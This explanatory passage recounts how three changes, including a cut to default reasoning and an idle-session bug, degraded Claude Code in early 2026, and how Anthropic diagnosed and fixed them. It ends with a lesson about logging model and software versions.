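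Besides the idle-session bug and the instruction to keep messages short, a third change contributed to the complaints about Claude Code in early 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. Its tests had correctly shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but they couldn't show which mattered more to users. Users said they preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

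The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different versions of the program from the public, which made the problems harder for them to notice. Even when Anthropic tested the public version, an unrelated change to how it displayed reasoning hid the idle-session bug in most sessions. The company took more than a week to find the cause, and it credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an audit of 6,852 of her session files.

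Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version and to run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It will also test the effect of each line by removing it. Changes that might make the model less capable will reach users gradually, after a waiting period.

Anthropic also used the idle-session bug to test its automated code reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. The company is now giving the reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

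The shop can trace such faults more easily if it records which model, instructions and software version were used in each conversation. If complaints rise only among customers who got the version released on Tuesday, staff know which change to examine first.
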